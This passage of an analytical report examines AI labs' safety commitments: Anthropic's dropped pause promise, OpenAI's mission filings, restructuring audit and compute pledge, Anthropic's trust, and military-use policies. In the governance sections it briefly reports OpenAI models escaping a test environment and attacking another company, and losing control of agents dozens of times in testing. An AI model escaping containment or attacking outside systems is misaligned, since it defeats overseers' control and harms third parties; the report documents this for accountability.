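This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding one model does nothing about a similar model that is already available. It causes problems when every lab reasons the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs each refuse to release any model that would add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. A sixth lab then releases a model that adds three points. With that model available, a similar one from any of the five might add only half a point, so all five can release theirs. Together they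 add 2.5 points without any of them breaking its rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

Meta changed its instruction for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the accompanying text sets conditions that make this less than a complete reversal. A high-risk model is one that would give significant help toward a catastrophic outcome. Meta may deploy such a model only after it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it needs strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu therefore recorded the change as moving in both directions. Meta's default has shifted from refusing release to allowing it under conditions, and Meta itself judges whether those conditions hold.

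### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says this mostly failed because the test results were unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

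Governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards that Anthropic had in mind for its higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the missing levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

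Anthropic now argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

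Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning. If Anthropic paused while the evidence of danger was unclear, he expects that outsiders would think it deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He argues that whoever is leading a race is often the most credible person to propose a draw, so a company that fell behind would have less influence over regulation. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that he could describe them in advance, so he does not want Anthropic to commit to pausing.

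Karnofsky's other argument is about honesty. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But he also does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he would rather they admitted it.

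Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic's options. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping it but using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer Anthropic's actual choice to drop the promise openly and offer other measures.

### The case for keeping it

The critics reply that a promise to pause is useful precisely because keeping it requires sacrifice. A lab that would lose little by pausing needs no promise to make it do so. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky thinks companies with little real interest in safety would abandon the promise as soon as it clearly began to constrain them. He considers Anthropic's case different because the promise was already distorting the company's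 work. That may be true, but the two cases would look much the same to an outsider, because in both a lab withdraws its promise before having to keep it.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as giving up hard commitments and relying instead on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Mowshowitz still thinks it is better to break a commitment openly now than silently later, especially just before a release. His larger complaint, repeated in a second post, is that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz's complaint holds even if version 3.0 is the better policy, because people had already acted on the earlier one.

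Williams and Freund share some of these concerns despite their overall approval. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Doing so in breach of a promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but they expect a much weaker reaction to a published report that admits the risk and defends the release. They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also argued that if competition was the real problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. The company's chief executive has since made more specific demands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the speed at which AI systems improve their successors.

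Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 gives both sides some support. To meet the standard, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes these would be easier to evade if Anthropic had never had such a policy. A critic could conclude that the threat of a pause works. But Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and notes that ASL-3 was achievable in a way that the higher levels were not. If he is right, Anthropic will probably keep meeting its safety goals without the threat.

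### Learning or retreat

A lab could publish the same new policy whether it had learned from experience or was backing away from a burdensome promise. Telling which happened requires other evidence, starting with when the lab made the change.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. The timing supports the critics' claim that Anthropic dropped its promise when it came under pressure.

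However, crossing the threshold it was approaching would not by itself have required a pause. Anthropic instead had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 the same day, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than its predecessor. The thresholds that Karnofsky thought would force a pause were higher, but the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years.

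Karnofsky says that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, which would make it less of a reaction to any one model. Outsiders cannot check when he began. He also says that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal, and that this moment "could be relatively soon". Anthropic therefore acted early, but knew that it might soon have to keep the promise.

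It is easier to establish whether a lab announced the change. Anthropic openly announced its 2026 withdrawal, as OpenAI and Meta did with their changes, but it was less open about its 2024 revision. Zhu found that the company's account did not mention that interim measures had replaced the pause. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the update was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company could reply that the interim measures had to give the same assurance, but a reader of the changelog would not have learned that it had dropped its general promise to pause.

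Anthropic has delivered much of what it offered in return for the 2026 change. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it had gone ahead with them. The first appeared in February and the second on 14 August. The August report covered events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. Anthropic had introduced that allowance only a week before 15 July.

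Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, by launching ambitious security research projects and by finishing an internal report on how its data retention policies affected its safeguards. A harder goal was to find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after it built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that public goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

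EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap includes a further goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI development should go.

Outside review is the least developed replacement. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. In February it said that its models did not yet require one and that it was running pilots. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. Karnofsky gives two reasons for not requiring review sooner. A reviewer's public criticism would be hard to answer without revealing secrets, and suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees have social ties to the AI safety community and may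 become major donors to its nonprofits. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, which goes further than the policy requires.

None of these measures can stop a release, as the old promise could, at least on paper. Anthropic can conclude in a risk report that the danger is high and still release the model. If it justifies the release largely by comparison with its rivals, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Missing a roadmap goal is embarrassing but does not delay a release, and an outside reviewer can object but has no veto. The public gets more information than under the old policy but less assurance about what Anthropic will do.

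On 30 November 2026, however, Anthropic slowed down without any promise requiring it to, as OpenAI had in August. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to the release of a single model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a delay to the release of new advanced models in general. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

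The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's conduct can exceed its written commitments. It is also relevant to the argument that a company harms itself by slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, is weak evidence. A six-week delay also does not refute Karnofsky, who was talking about significant slowdowns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the company's wider record mixed, saying that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

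Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, so it is again asking more of the whole industry than it will do alone. It may also extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Under version 1.0, an outsider could have compared a decision to resume with the written standard for the model's safety level, but this time the decision depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied.

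## Mission statements, usage principles and corporate structure

A lab's leaders can rewrite its safety framework whenever they agree to. Corporate charters and agreements with regulators are harder to change, and they also determine who leads the lab and whose interests those leaders must consider. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual structures to protect a public mission from investors, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of the three for the AI Now Institute, a research group, concludes that all of them resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. There are exceptions, including Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but it is hard to tell from outside whether much of the protection works.

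### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American nonprofits state their mission each year on Form 990, a public tax return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) gives the wording from each of OpenAI's nine returns.

| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | The goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI wants to help build "safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. |
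| 2018–2019 | The sentence about sharing plans and capabilities openly is gone. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI also aims to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". |
| 2022–2023 | "Benefits humanity" becomes "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". |

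These six wordings make five changes, one fewer than in Gioino's headline. The 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, drew attention because it no longer included "safely". Gioino writes that the word was in every earlier filing, but it appears only in the texts for 2022 and 2023. Before that OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology", and the 2024 text omits that phrase too. It also drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which was in every earlier version. That phrase was arguably more awkward to keep than "safely", because OpenAI was about to take on investors with no cap on their profits.

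The tax returns give a misleading date for the change in OpenAI's mission statement. The company's 2018 Charter already used nearly the same words as the 2024 version, so for several years OpenAI's public description of its mission differed from the one it gave the tax authority. When it announced its restructuring, the company said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". In June, it used the 2024 wording again in a public policy agenda that also listed safety policies (OpenAI, 2026). The revision partly brought the tax returns into line with the Charter, so the returns alone don't show that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as it turned to profit.

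A mission on a tax return describes an organisation's purpose but doesn't oblige it to do anything specific. The legal mission in a corporate charter has more force, but OpenAI's is a stated priority, too broad for a single act to break. Alnoor Ebrahim, the nonprofit scholar at Tufts University who first noticed that the word "safely" was missing, argues that because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He is right about the mission, but the company's charter now has a separate and much more specific clause on safety decisions, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in 2025.

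### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more unusual commitment in the Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, because it worried that the final stage of building AGI could become a race with too little time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

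The Charter's promise goes further than any pause in a safety framework, since OpenAI would be giving up the race for good. Newer clauses have the opposite effect, letting labs relax their safeguards because of a rival, but they apply when the rival is careless, while the Charter's promise applies only when it is careful. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful and how close it is to AGI, so it could avoid the obligation without withdrawing the promise.

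OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise in its Charter. As part of its restructuring, it agreed to publish the Charter as the principles by which the new company would pursue its mission. In September 2026, lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, audited that agreement for Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring. They found the Charter still online with the promise intact and rated OpenAI compliant, though the rating covers only publication. They also found little public evidence of how OpenAI now regards the promise, and they asked the company to explain how it would carry it out.

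Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI running internally before 2027. If he is roughly right and OpenAI's rivals are within months of it, one of them may already meet the Charter's two-year trigger. OpenAI also sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, as it did in its post about the White House pledges. The auditors object because the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. OpenAI could hand the work to a careful rival and still fulfill that mission, but not a mission to build AGI itself.

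### How OpenAI restructured

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. Its initial plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based, investigated that plan and then a revised one, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, conducted its own review. Both states let the revised plan go ahead in late October 2025. The restructuring had four main parts:

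1. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company's shares, a stake now worth close to $200 billion.
2. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the cap on profits disappeared. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.
3. The Foundation also received a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.
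4. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models, became a committee of the Foundation's board.

Gioino describes the Foundation as having ceded 74% of its control, but 74% is the share of the company that others own. The Foundation's Class N shares would let it choose every director even if it owned only 1% of the company.

In return for letting the plan proceed, the two states obtained 20 concessions. They recorded these in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California and in a statement of no objection from Delaware. The most important concern safety and the Foundation's independence:

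- When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave out stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can require safeguards up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director must also sit only on the Foundation's board.
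- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, free of charge.
- The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create new stock that votes on directors.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance profit against other interests. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". Whether they do depends heavily on the meaning of "safety and security", which OpenAI has not published. The phrase could cover little more than whether to release a model with dangerous abilities,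 or it could extend to how fast to train its successor or which contracts to sign. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also unpublished, so outsiders don't know which decisions it can block.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. The auditors want it to confirm that the Foundation's power over appointments and the committee's contractual rights would continue afterward.

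### Auditing the concessions

The September 2026 audit is the most detailed public check of whether OpenAI has met its obligations under the agreements. The auditors rated 20 provisions and left out standard contractual terms.

| Rating | Number | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's control of appointments; unchanged mission; published Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
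| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets kept in California; written consent for major changes; the committee's status and approval right; its chair's role; regular meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice of changes; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent board committees |
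| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the first annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |

OpenAI's result depends on how one treats missing evidence. The auditors presumed compliance where they saw no sign of a breach, even when they had almost no evidence, as with the meetings with the attorneys general, about which nothing is public. On this basis, OpenAI is keeping 13 of the 20 provisions (65%). Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House pledges, gave zero whenever they found no public proof. By their rule, OpenAI would be keeping five (25%). Outsiders cannot check the eight provisions that make up the difference.

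Four of the five confirmed provisions concern an address, a share class or a published text. Only the committee's power to halt releases involves conduct, and the evidence for it is court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who described two formal requests for delays. The requests are encouraging, because a safety body that never delays anything might have no real power. His testimony also suggests that the committee does more than OpenAI has disclosed.

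The auditors' main reason for doubting that OpenAI was following the mission-only rule was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The incident is weak evidence of a violation because the rule governs what directors consider, and directors who considered only the mission could still approve poor safeguards. It would be more useful to know whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack and whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes, but the auditors do not know either.

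The auditors' case on resources is stronger. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the auditors found no public evidence that it had staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI might have provided support privately, since the agreement that covers it is not public. But the Foundation had announced several hires for its grantmaking, so it would probably have announced any for oversight too. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company's safety work under the 2025 agreements.

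Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most of the board is independent in a narrow sense. The auditors regard a majority of directors as entangled with OpenAI's business, for example because they run companies that are significant customers. The agreements let the board decide whether such ties matter, which makes the independence provision very hard to breach.

The auditors opposed the restructuring and still consider it "a major loss for the public", but their ratings are cautious, and they credit OpenAI where they can. They note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is supposed to govern dangerous models, predates the restructuring and so does not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

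### What happened next

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI settled one of the two open ratings by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work there, to the Foundation's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, calls this the bare minimum and says it came at the last minute. OpenAI complied with the agreements, which asked for one such director, about six weeks before the deadline. The "bare minimum" criticism is better founded, because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit solely on its board. The other nine also sit on the board of the company they are meant to oversee, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in July.

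The other open rating concerned the annual report, which OpenAI had not yet published when the auditors wrote. The first was due around the end of October 2026. The auditors asked for details including how often the committee had delayed a model, what staff it had and when it learned of safety incidents. A report without those details could satisfy the agreement but leave most of the "presumed" ratings unchanged.

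The *OpenAI Report Card* also examines directors' business interests, using documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The report calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings show conflicts of interest, but whether anyone acted improperly depends on who took part in each decision. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it.

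In May, a group of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit California's agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face incident, and served a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the office sued OpenAI on 16 November.

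The lawsuit takes a different route from the one the coalition proposed. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, general assurances in blog posts could have more legal force than many commitments in safety frameworks, because customers and the public relied on those assurances. The defendants include the Foundation, whose committee was supposed to provide the oversight.

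Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The company told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The 2025 concessions included regular meetings with the attorney general, which the auditors had presumed were taking place. If they were, they evidently did not give Bonta the information he wanted.

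OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would matter little to OpenAI unless a court counted very many violations. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter more.

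### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose most of the board.

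Anthropic described the arrangement to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can decide the other three. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders. This protects Anthropic equally from investors who might want it to spend less on safety and those who might want it to spend more.

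Neither special share has a claim on profits. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

To protect safety, OpenAI relies on a strict rule that its directors must follow when making safety decisions, but nearly all of the people who enforce it also run the company. Anthropic relies on trustees who are separate from its board and choose directors. Those directors must still weigh stockholders' interests when deciding on safety, because the ordinary balancing rule applies to all their decisions. Outsiders can check Anthropic's arrangement more easily, because they can see who appointed a director but not what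 the director considered.

Even so, the trust has not always had a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a resignation in May. On 7 October, the trust had therefore chosen three of the six directors in office, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have filled the seat at any time. The trust agreement was also unpublished then, so outsiders could not see when shareholders could override the trustees.

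The existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October its members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a strong check on investors but a weaker one on founders and employees.

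### Military use

Rules on military use are a useful test of published principles, because relaxing them can win a lab large government contracts. Several labs have relaxed theirs. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which grades labs on safety, says that companies once broadly prohibited military work, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among those that now seek it.

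Google's prohibition was the most explicit. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the company published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google removed these prohibitions. It promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Critics of a contract to build AI for a weapon could once have cited a clear promise against it, but they must now argue from international law, which Google can more easily dispute.

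OpenAI changed its usage policy more quietly. Until January 2024 the policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still banned using OpenAI's models to develop or use weapons, but dropped the ban on military and warfare uses. OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer and easier to read, and the public learned of the deletion from the news site The Intercept. This was a silent revision by the standard that Zhu applies to safety frameworks. OpenAI then said that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools, fitted its mission. The nonprofit still controlled the whole business at the time, but this did not keep the ban in place.

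Anthropic had sought military work too, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the two sides disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei refused to drop these exceptions. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

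The contract was small for Anthropic. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to securities filings cited by Lévesque, so $200 million would have been about 0.6% of that. The designation was the serious threat, because it could have pushed defence contractors and other cautious customers to drop Claude. The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable publicity and new users. By November the company could raise about $117 billion from share sales, according to Zinner, which suggests that it had absorbed the damage. The refusal is still good evidence of what the company would give up, because Amodei accepted the risk in February, when he could not have known how things would turn out.

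Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the contract contained similar limits, then amended the wording within days after critics called the limits too weak. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract, and the September auditors listed this among the questions OpenAI should answer. If using a model in war counts as a matter of "safety and security", the directors were obliged to disregard financial considerations.

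Anthropic's refusal came two days after version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In the same week, the company withdrew its promise to pause, partly because competitors would not pause too, but kept two limits on military use even though a competitor was ready to take its place. Anthropic might have lost its position among the leading labs by pausing, whereas the two limits put only part of its business at risk.

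## Money and computing power given to safety work

AI labs have a limited supply of specialised chips, which they divide among training new models, serving customers and doing research. A chip assigned to safety research is not earning money or speeding up the next model. How a lab divides its compute (computing power) is therefore stronger evidence of its priorities than a mission statement, though outsiders rarely see the figures. In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute, and people still disagree about what it meant and whether OpenAI has kept it.

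### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. The company promised that, over the following four years, research on aligning superintelligence would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date".

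The percentage applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That compute was for a research problem rather than for one team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias.

Other accounts soon made the wording less precise. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include compute it had yet to buy. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a post in which Leike himself said that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

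In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had depended on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that its allocation never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could request extra chips between budget rounds, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests.

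Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported them under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the shortage did begin that early, the conflict over Altman cannot fully explain it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

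The New Yorker later reported the size of the shortfall in an article about Altman, which its reporters discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The team received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary of the article, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary does not specify whether this is a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of all the compute OpenAI had while the team existed.

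### Which promise the figures would break

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years with most of the rest in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then doubled its use each year to 200, 400 and 800. It would have used 1,500 units over the four years.

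| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all compute every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The wording best fits a total of 20 units. The total could be 80 if "compute" meant a fleet of chips, since a fifth of the fleet could supply 20 units in every year it ran. The wording does not support 300, although many readers understood the pledge that way. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised just over 1% of the compute it would use in those four years. If its use had instead tripled each year, the total would have been 4,000 units and the pledge 0.5% of that.

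In the first year of this example, 1–2% of compute is one or two units, whichever base the New Yorker meant. That is less than the five units that spending evenly would require, and far less than 20. It would be consistent with a promise to spend most of the compute at the end. OpenAI also had a plausible reason to wait, because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

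The team's share also excludes any computing power that other teams used for superintelligence research. For the total to reach five units, other teams would have had to use three or four, more than the team itself received as OpenAI's chief bet. That is possible, but if OpenAI had been trying to reach five units, it would have had good reason to approve the team's requests for more chips.

The pledge is hard to test before the period ends because OpenAI can allocate the compute unevenly. In the table's second row, OpenAI provides only six of the 20 units in the first three years and still keeps the pledge by providing the other 14 in the fourth. Those 14 units would be 1.75% of that year's compute, so OpenAI could keep the pledge without ever giving alignment more than 2% of a year's compute. A steady 1–2% of each year's compute would total 15 to 30 units, which could fall short of the pledge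 or exceed it.

The four years end in July 2027. By early December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed, and at an even rate a company would have used about 17 of the 20 units. Kahn's reporting is good evidence that OpenAI did not support the team as its announcement had led people to expect, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which the company still has time to keep.

### A broader purpose and no deadline

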